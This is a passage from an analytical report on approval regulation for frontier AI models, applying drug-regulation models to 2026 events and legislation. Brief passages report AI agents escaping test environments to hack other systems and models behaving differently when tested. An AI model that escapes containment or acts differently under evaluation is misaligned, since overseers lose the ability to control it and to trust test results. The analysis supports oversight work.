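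Setting a requirement for both companies can avoid this. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.6 and gets 52% of the revenue, and the final product must reach 1.1, the general-purpose developer earns 0.78 and the specialist earns 0.81. Both earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is safer.

This model assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and that safer products always earn more, so it does not cover false passes or dangerous abilities that customers want. But it gives a reason not to exempt frontier developers by testing only the products built on their models. In an approval regime, charging the fee or bond to the general-purpose developer would also keep a specialist with modest sales from paying an amount meant to deter a company with billions at stake.

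## Would the regulator really refuse a frontier model?

Fees, bonds and waiting periods deter an AI developer only if it expects the regulator to refuse a model that fails its test. Suppose the test passes 5% of dangerous models, but developers think there is a 10% chance that the regulator will approve a failed model anyway. A dangerous model's chance of approval then rises from 5% to 14.5%. If approval is worth $1 billion, the testing cost and fee needed to deter its developer rise from $50 million to $145 million. If no dangerous model could pass the test, the testing cost and fee would still have to total $100 million.

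Developers will expect a refusal if the regulator has the legal power to refuse, is willing to use it, applies a standard they know in advance, and can catch and punish anyone who releases a model without approval. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 is some evidence of how a government behaves when it wants to stop a release.

### How pressure changes the standard

In the example used for Henry and Ottaviani's model, payoffs of 1 and −4 gave a myopic cutoff of 0.8, and refusing cost the regulator nothing. But refusing a popular AI model could anger customers, investors and politicians. Suppose this costs the regulator 2, whether or not the model is good. It is now indifferent when:

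q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4 = −2

This gives q = 0.4. A developer whose model starts at a belief of 0.4 can win approval without running a single test.

The table shows what happens to 100 models that start at 0.4, of which 40 are good. It assumes that research is free and each developer requests approval only once.

| Cost of refusing | Myopic cutoff | Models approved | Bad models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
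| 0 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 57 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 67 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 |

All the extra approvals go to bad models, because the regulator already approves all 40 good ones when there is no pressure.

Pressure can also work against a developer. Suppose the president dislikes a company, and approving its model lowers the regulator's payoff by 1. The cutoff then rises to 1, so the regulator must be certain the model is good before approving it. The company has little reason to make its model safer or to pay for tests, since no realistic amount of evidence will be enough.

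### A regulator that learns under pressure

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models a regulator that faces political pressure while it is still learning about a product. He mainly has the FDA in mind. As trial results arrive, the agency revises its estimate of how many people the drug would harm each year. Approval brings a political payoff, which is larger when more people have the disease and more people lobby for them. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public. A recall does not repair the damage, because observers conclude that the agency should never have approved the drug.

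With complete information, the agency would approve any drug whose yearly harm was below the discount rate multiplied by the political payoff. If the discount rate is 10% and the payoff matters as much to the agency as avoiding harm to 50 patients, it would accept up to 5 harmed patients a year. If lobbying doubles the payoff, it would accept up to 10. While the agency is still uncertain about the harm, it requires an estimate lower than this limit, because further results might show that the drug is more dangerous than it looks.

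Carpenter proves that a larger political payoff makes approvals quicker. He also proves that some products never win approval even if the agency cannot formally reject anything, because it can keep waiting. A frontier model may have only months before a successor replaces it, so an AI regulator could effectively block one with a much shorter delay than a drug regulator would need.

In the model, patients who already have a treatment press less for a new one, even a better one, so the agency faces the most pressure over the first drug for a disease. If AI works the same way, pressure will be greatest for the first model with a valuable new ability, which is also the model the regulator knows least about. But in AI, a rival product could instead increase the pressure to approve a model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting American models could help Chinese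 competitors, and that argument gets stronger as the competitors' models improve.

Carpenter also finds that frequent applicants get quicker approval, because the agency knows them better. This can hold even for a company with a below-average safety record. If an AI regulator approved models from the largest developers faster than those from newcomers, that alone would not prove political favouritism.

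### Can a reputation form with so few decisions?

Concern for its reputation could stop the regulator from giving in to pressure to approve. If the regulator loses 2 by refusing, it would have to lose 14 from a bad approval, instead of 4, for the cutoff to return to 0.8. At a belief of 0.8, one approval in five is bad, so the extra 10 adds 2 to the average loss from approving, which offsets the 2 lost by refusing.

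The FDA has had many chances to build a reputation. Carpenter counts more than 10,000 new drug applications between 1950 and 2004, or about 185 a year, whereas an AI regulator might see ten applications a year.

Suppose developers initially think the regulator is equally likely to be firm, refusing every failed model, or soft, refusing half of them. Each refusal of a failed model doubles the odds that the regulator is firm, so five in a row raise the probability from 50% to 97%. If one application in five fails, an agency with 185 applications a year could reach that point in about seven weeks, while one with ten would need two and a half years. It would take even longer if the veto deterred developers from submitting models that were likely to fail.

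A regulator with few decisions ahead of it also has less to gain from a reputation for firmness. Suppose that reputation is worth 0.02 to the regulator on each later application, that the regulator discounts the future at 11% a year, and that it loses 2 by refusing a popular product. If it receives 185 applications a year, the reputation is worth about 34, so it refuses. If it receives only ten, the reputation is worth 1.8, and it gives in.

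A single decision about an AI model may matter far more than one about a drug, which would make the regulator's reputation more valuable and draw more attention to each refusal. The FDA gained a great deal from refusing to approve thalidomide, and Carpenter describes that refusal as important to the wider powers the agency received in 1962. But people knew the refusal was right because the drug had injured children in other countries, and a regulator that keeps a dangerous AI model from everyone will usually have no such proof.

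### What happened in June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not give the government a veto over model releases. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority.

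The rules came under pressure before anyone applied them. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure was 30 days, which is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it.

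Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, as Cai and Haslett reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. In its letter, the department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

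The order was a clumsy substitute for a veto. It applied only to foreign nationals, but it shut the models down for everyone because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept selling to Americans.

The government had reasons to act quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain or use the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An investor in Anthropic had also given officials the warning,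 which made it harder to dismiss. Suspending a model while checking such a report is reasonable if the possible harm is large and irreversible.

It is less clear that the evidence distinguished Fable from models the government left alone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, some much weaker, could reproduce the one attack demonstration at issue. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also said the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

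A veto makes developers screen themselves only if it is more likely to block dangerous models than safe ones. Suppose the government withdraws 30% of approved models for reasons unrelated to safety. With a $1 billion prize and a test that passes 80% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, these withdrawals cost a developer with a safe model $240 million on average. A developer with a dangerous model loses only $15 million on average, because its model would probably have failed the test anyway.

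The government soon relented. On 26 June, it let selected companies and agencies use Mythos after Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff for joint research and computing power for tests. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say whether the government had made these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

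OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, and it suggests that a threat can change a developer's behaviour even if the government never carries it out. But the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. Developers learned from both episodes to expect a delay of two or three weeks rather than a refusal.

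### A standard that outsiders cannot see

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries about a president deciding in secret which companies may release a model, especially when the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

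The libertarian Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, with no published expert assessment and no clear route of appeal. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and follow a procedure that Congress set.

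Cato also says that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But in June the government forced Anthropic's model Fable off the market, even though Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards before release. If taking part offers so little protection, developers have less reason to submit to the tests.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies may see the details. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the rules (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them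 with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework.

The government may not have much of a standard to publish. A columnist at Semafor argues that it has not worked out how to evaluate these models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS. If they are right, publishing the framework would do little to help developers predict a decision.

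A standard that developers cannot see weakens deterrence because they can hope that it is lenient. If they think the regulator is equally likely to use a strict test that passes 5% of dangerous models or a lax one that passes 45%, they will expect a dangerous model to pass 25% of the time. If approval is worth $1 billion, deterring them would take $250 million in testing costs and fees, compared with $50 million if they knew the test was strict.

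Secrecy also makes it easier for the regulator to give in to pressure, because if it waives a secret standard, the company that benefits may be the only outsider who knows.

Some secrecy is useful, though, because publishing the exact tests would let developers rehearse for them and could show attackers what to try. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing the level of computing power or ability at which a model needs review. The regulator could also publish the pass mark and what happens to a model that fails.

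### Europe's powers and the bills in Congress

The European Union has a clearer legal basis for acting. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

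The Commission can therefore test a model and act on the result. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so this is more a power to intervene than a veto over release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could show how willing the Commission is to use its powers.

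Regulators often have less influence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The table uses their descriptions to compare the bills with the rules already in force.

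| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Approval required before release? | Veto tied to test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In force | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Partly: the Commission can test a model and restrict it |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes, provided approval depends on the evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not described | Partly: the government could block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
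| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not described | Partly: the government could block a model and place evaluators inside companies |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to approval regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting a binding standard that the model must meet, so developers could still struggle to predict a refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, the act's co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question its decisions. The SAFE AI Act could give the regulator much better information, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

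### Catching a release without approval

A developer might also release a model without asking for approval. Suppose it would earn $1 billion if it weren't caught, but if it were, the regulator would stop the sale at once and fine it $2 billion. The developer would expect to lose money if its chance of being caught were above one in three. If the fine were only $100 million, that chance would have to be above 91%.

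Carpenter and Ezell explain why drug companies seldom try to sell a drug without approval. The regulator knows who they are, their trials take place in hospitals and clinics that others oversee, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. A company that sold an unapproved drug would have trouble hiding it and finding anyone to pay for it, but AI has no equivalent of the insurers.

AI development does rely on concentrated computing power. Training a frontier model requires large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power could report big training runs to the regulator even if the developer did not. The expense may also keep the number of frontier developers small. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a possibility that could fade, since better algorithms make training cheaper and people can improve an existing model without training a new one.

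For now, a regulator would easily notice that a well-known company was selling a new frontier model. It would find it harder to tell whether the model was the version it had approved. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator might be fully informed about the original model and never see a modified one. Banks are supervised far more closely, and US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

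Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a harder case still. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A veto therefore has to work before release, and US law could make that difficult. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

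### Making a refusal believable

A credible veto would start with a statute that requires approval before release and specifies which test results justify refusal. A clearer law has wide support. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and Conner and Cato want Congress to replace the current arrangement.

The statute should also make refusal the default. Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model, after which the developer can go ahead unless officials use another power to stop it. If a model could not go on sale until the regulator approved it, officials under pressure would have to sign a decision to release it, and would find it harder to let a doubtful model through by doing nothing.

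Publishing the reasons for every decision would help a regulator with few cases build a reputation faster, particularly if those decisions covered resubmissions and major updates. Courts could then check whether the regulator had followed its own standard. Conner also suggests letting Congress override restrictions on a model. That would protect companies from a vindictive president, but a developer whose model had failed review could then lobby Congress as well as the regulator. A 10% chance of an override would weaken deterrence as much as a 10% chance that the regulator gave in.

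The regulator would also find it easier to refuse a full release if it could offer limited access instead. Suppose that political pressure reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 if it lets only trusted partners use a model, compared with 2 if it refuses outright, and that limiting access has no other effect. It would then approve a full release only at a belief of 0.7 or more, instead of 0.4. The government did something similar with Mythos in June when it restored access for selected organisations first. But a national regulator cannot use any of these tools on a model released abroad, and a veto over release does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

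## Are test results informative enough for the game to work?

A regulator willing to refuse dangerous models still has to identify them. Most of the AI examples so far have used a test that passes 80% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. Those rates come from an example about drug trials, and the rates for a frontier safety test could be much closer together.

### When most unsafe models pass

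Suppose a test passes 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. By the break-even condition, developers with unsafe models stay out only if C is at least 60% of R. If approval is worth $1 billion, the test and any fee must together cost at least $600 million to keep them out. If the test passed only 5% of unsafe models, $50 million would be enough.

A charge that large is also hard to set correctly. A $600 million charge works only if approval is worth between $667 million and $1 billion to the developer. Below that range, a developer with a safe model would not apply, and above it, a developer with an unsafe model would. With the more accurate test, a $50 million charge works if approval is worth anywhere from $62.5 million to $1 billion.

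The regulator also learns little from a pass. If 40 of every 100 AI models are safe, 36 safe models and 36 unsafe ones will pass, so the regulator's belief that a model is safe rises only from 0.4 to 0.5. The belief reaches 0.8, the myopic cutoff in the example used for Henry and Ottaviani's model, only after five passes in a row, and only if the results are independent.

| Passes in a row | Belief that the model is safe | Safe models that get this far | Unsafe models that get this far |
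|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 59% | 8% |

Requiring five passes would reduce the charge needed for a $1 billion prize to $78 million, but the regulator would refuse 41% of safe models. A failure is more informative than a pass. Only 4 of the 28 models that fail a single test are safe, so one failure lowers the regulator's belief in a model's safety from 0.4 to 0.14. With a test like this, the regulator can justify a refusal after far fewer results than an approval.

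### Why repeated passes may add little

Tests are not independent if the same unsafe models keep passing them. Suppose 30% of unsafe models have a danger that none of the tests covers, so they pass as often as safe models do. The other unsafe models pass each test 47% of the time, so the overall false-pass rate is still 60%. Five passes now raise the belief that a model is safe to 0.67, instead of the 0.84 that independent tests would give. More tests of the same kind can never raise it above 0.69.

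AI benchmarks overlap a good deal. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that a leaderboard of six benchmarks behaves like about 1.7 independent measures. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), only 12 of 54 benchmarks added independent information, by the paper's cutoff for correlation. This overlap does not prove that the tests make the same mistakes, because the figures are based on how benchmarks rank models, and two accurate tests would also rank models alike. But a regulator shouldn't count six passes on such tests as six separate pieces of evidence.

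Safety benchmarks often have the opposite problem, because they rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared safety rankings on four benchmarks and found no more agreement than chance would produce. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that even benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often rank models differently. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so the paper doesn't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But if four tests measure four separate dangers, the regulator has only one weak result for each.

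More evidence helps most when it comes from a different kind of test. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that two sources of evidence should raise confidence in them if the sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. For example, a regulator might combine tests of a model's behaviour with a study of its internal workings.

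A regulator worried about several dangers might also use a checklist and refuse any model that fails even one item. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a model in which, as in Bates and colleagues' model, each developer pays a fee for a licence whose value depends on the evidence. It shows that a checklist can make perfect screening impossible even when the regulator could screen perfectly for each item alone.

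Suppose a checklist requires a model to answer at least 85% of questions acceptably in each of two areas. Model A scores 100% and 80%, and Model B scores 80% and 100%, so both fail. A developer that sends each question to A or B at random will score 90% in both areas and pass. The expected value of any licence for this mixture is the average of its expected values for A and B. So if the developer can't expect to profit from a licence for either model, it can't expect to profit from one for the mixture.

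The regulator sees only outputs, so it can't distinguish the mixture from a single model that scores 90% in both areas. It must either keep that single model out along with A and B, or offer a licence that A or B could profit from. Setting a minimum for the average of the two scores would solve the mathematical problem, but A and B would both qualify with an average of 90%, which is a poor solution if each area covers a separate danger.

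The same paper tested its licences on two image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. One often relied on whether the background was water or land, which the regulator wanted to discourage. That classifier did not recover its fee, while the other earned the largest licence available. The difference came mainly from hard images, such as a waterbird on land. The two did about equally well on easy images, so adding more of those would have done little to separate them.

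### When the regulator does not see every test

Carpenter and Ting, Henry and Ottaviani, and McClellan all assume that the regulator sees every test. Suppose a developer can run a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time, and can run it three times in private and report only a pass. If the results are independent, almost every safe model and 94% of unsafe ones will have a pass to report. A regulator that understands this should raise its probability that the model is safe only from 0.4 to 0.42. If it saw one pass and two failures, it should lower that probability to 0.06.

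Developers have already selected results this way on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a competing developer. The leaderboard also measures popularity, not safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, treats selective disclosure in safety testing as a future possibility.

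Researchers without billions at stake also select which results to write up. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a study in which researchers never wrote up 64.6% of projects with insignificant results, compared with 4.4% of those with strongly significant results.

Herresthal shows that requiring full disclosure can still backfire for a product already on sale. In her model, tests are free, and the firm would voluntarily withdraw a product it thought dangerous enough.

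Suppose the regulator wants to keep a product on sale only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, but the firm is willing to sell it at 30%. Of 100 such products, 85 are safe and 15 are unsafe. A test would prove 51 of the safe products safe and 3 of the unsafe ones unsafe. It would be inconclusive for the other 46, of which 34, or 74%, are safe.

If results are public, the regulator will withdraw all 46 products with inconclusive results, so firms would rather not test, and all 15 unsafe products stay on sale. If firms can test in private, they will run the test, withdraw the 3 products they learn are unsafe and say nothing about the rest. The regulator can work this out, so it should be 88% confident that each of the remaining 97 products is safe and leave them on sale, which makes both sides better off than if results were public.

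Secrecy hurts the regulator when the two standards are close. If firms wanted to be 72% sure, they would run the test even if the results were public, and secrecy would only let them keep the 46 doubtful products on sale. The regulator can also look at the results only some of the time. Herresthal finds that when secrecy helps both sides, the regulator does best by looking as often as it can while the firm still wants to test.

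This argument for secrecy is weaker for tests before release than for tests on AI systems already on sale. In the main version of the model, a regulator that would refuse an untested product never gains from hidden testing, because the firm has to produce evidence anyway.

The regulator could require developers to register their pre-release tests. A developer would record the model version, method and pass mark before each test, and report the result afterwards, whatever it was. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-eval, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in this way. Registration would be harder to enforce than it is for drugs, because an AI developer can run a test on its own computers without anyone else knowing. To address this, the regulator could accept only registered tests run by an outside evaluator, though the developer could still rehearse for them.

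### When the developer chooses the test

Even if a developer reports every result honestly, it may choose a test that makes its model look good. In *Designing persuasive experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) propose a rule for deciding which tests to accept. The regulator commits to accepting any design the developer submits, as long as the regulator's average gain from acting on the results would be above a set minimum.

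The table applies this rule to 100 models, 40 of which are safe. The regulator again gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 4 from approving an unsafe one.

| Proposed test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Regulator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ideal test | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| One test with pass rates of 90% and 60% | 36 | 36 | 0, because it would refuse even models that pass |
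| Five independent tests of that kind, all passed | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| One test with pass rates of 80% and 5% | 32 | 3 | 20 |

If the minimum is 20, only the last test is acceptable. But the developer could propose a test that passes 36 safe models and 4 unsafe ones. The regulator would still gain 20, and developers would win 40 approvals instead of 35.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's costs or profits, both of which Tetenov's rule requires. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the minimum at the benefit of a conventional trial. Their trials can stop as soon as the results are clear enough, instead of always enrolling a fixed number of patients. In simulations based on past clinical trials, these designs gave the same benefit with over 48% fewer patients on average, which would save a drug company nearly $6 million.

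The regulator has to estimate a test's value before anyone runs it. For drugs, past trials help, but for an AI test the regulator would need to know how often safe and unsafe models pass. Many AI benchmarks don't even report how uncertain their scores are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper also points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

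Developers would have plenty of room to choose a favourable test. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a benchmark that ran agents in working software environments found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of cases, while one that used a language model to imitate the environment found failures in 23.9%. The two tested similar risks but also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the environment.

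Sometimes a developer has no good test to choose. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that recent models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Those tests could no longer show whether a model fell short of a dangerous level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They probably knew the model better than any outsider, but a regulator relying on their answers would again be trusting the firm's private information.

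Outside evaluators could choose harder tests and report the failures, but they would need enough time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure. A test also doesn't become more accurate because an outsider runs it. If 60% of unsafe models pass when the developer runs the test, about 60% may pass when someone else does.

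### Is the approved model the one people use?

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI model can change. Its developer can update it, and customers can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools that let it search the web and run programs. These changes can alter the model's risks, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell find the regulated product hard to define.

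The regulator needs more evidence if models can become unsafe after approval, even if few do. Suppose changes after approval make one safe model in ten unsafe. To be 80% confident that the model people will use is safe, the regulator must be 89% confident that the model it tested is safe. With the 90%/60% test, reaching 89% takes seven independent passes, compared with five for 80%.

Anthropic revised one of its system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests, because it had changed some safeguards after publishing the first version. The changes may have made the model safer, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the earlier test results applied to the changed product.

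A developer may also rely on test results for a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable one. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic therefore wrote no new risk report and relied on its assessment of Mythos Preview. That is reasonable for dangers that depend only on capability, but less convincing for others, since a weaker model can be easier to manipulate. According to the post, Opus 4.8 had become less resistant to attacks when operating a computer.

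Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The Evaluation Differential* that models may behave differently when tested.

Unclear product boundaries also make it harder to learn from experience. Drug regulators can combine the records of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If ten companies adapt a model in ten ways, regulators may learn little about the other nine versions from an accident with one. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators may therefore want to approve what these companies do as well. But the companies often have less expertise and know less about the model than the original developer.

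### Harms that nobody can count

All these calculations assume that the regulator can assign a probability to each outcome. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described what is now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell think this may apply to AI. They think AI may also pose a deeper problem, because it may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined.

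Suppose the regulator knows that a test passes 90% of safe models, but knows only that it passes between 5% and 60% of unsafe ones. After a pass, the regulator's probability that the model is safe could rise from 0.4 to anything between 0.5 and 0.92. If approval requires a probability of at least 0.8, Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine whether to approve the model.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty with a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. Their licences must be unprofitable for a developer with an unsafe model under every probability in the set. A regulator using this approach would have to assume a 60% false-pass rate, so C would again have to be at least 60% of R, even if the true rate was much lower. The method also can't cover a danger that the regulator has left out.

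Drug regulators have an easier job because they usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often damage occurs and what it leads to. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), a draft of the later paper, states as a condition for approval regulation that regulators must be able to list the harms and estimate their probabilities.

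Trials are also large enough to reveal many of those harms, but even a huge number of tests might not reveal the risk of a rare AI catastrophe. If an evaluator ran a million independent test conversations without a disaster, the true rate could still be about three in a million, which would mean about 3,000 disasters over a billion real conversations. This estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

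Much AI safety testing takes the form of red-teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests, which also tend to cover scenarios that someone has already thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against banning a product merely because someone can imagine it ending the world.

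A regulator could have fewer harms to consider if it approved a model only for a limited use. Anthropic already limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations. Suppose a limit like this keeps 40% of the benefit of a safe model but only 10% of the harm from an unsafe one. The regulator then gains 0.4 if the model is safe and loses 0.4 if it is unsafe, so its cutoff falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a single pass on the 90%/60% test is just enough for approval. If the limit reduced benefit and harm by the same proportion, the cutoff would stay at 0.8.

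Limits on use also depend on security. A company can shelve a failed drug with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal an AI model's weights or build a similar model.

### How AI compares with drugs

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The table summarises their comparison.

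| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | The law defines a new drug, usually by its molecule | Many people can change a model, and there is no clear measure of which models are risky |
| It can identify the firms | Companies that sponsor new drugs are usually well known | The main developers are known, but cheaper training could bring in many more |
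| Tests can measure the risks | Most harms are familiar and have established probability models | Some harms are hard to imagine, and tests may miss dangerous behaviour |
| It can see that testing takes place | Companies register drugs under study, and outside experts help to run trials | Developers' records are inconsistent, and many share little about their models |
| It can see that development takes place | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies make secret sales difficult | Computing suppliers could notice large training runs, but not every later change |
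| Other institutions help | Doctors, hospitals and courts also govern how people use drugs | Similar institutions are at an early stage |

They conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, "perhaps most important", the mismatch between AI evaluation and a system built on large samples and well-defined risks. They blame the mismatch on a lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

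Later work suggests the mismatch remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to prove with high confidence that a model cannot perform a dangerous task, because results depend heavily on the prompts and examples used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says test results are still hard to link to real-world harm, and that few evaluations use representative numbers of human participants.

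The mismatch is probably smaller for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can ask a model to break into a test system hundreds of times and count its successes, much as a clinical trial counts recoveries. The regulator would still have to estimate how much the model would help a real attacker. It is much less clear what an evaluator should count to measure the risk of humans losing control over AI.

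Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent, since drug testing was also crude when regulation began. Over the following decades, pharmacology, statistics and trial methods improved, and the law became stricter alongside them. Regulators also learned when they could rely on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Reports of AI incidents could similarly help researchers learn which test results predict harm.

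Lighter rules could provide some of this experience before a full approval system exists. Carpenter's draft adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could try parts of such a system without committing to all of it. Countries that tried different approaches could also learn from one another. These differences need not weaken standards, since European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards it.

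But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and frontier models change within months. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that learning from experience could fail for the most severe risks, because the first disaster might be hard to recover from. That would be a reason to start with stricter rules, even though the tests they rely on would still be weak.
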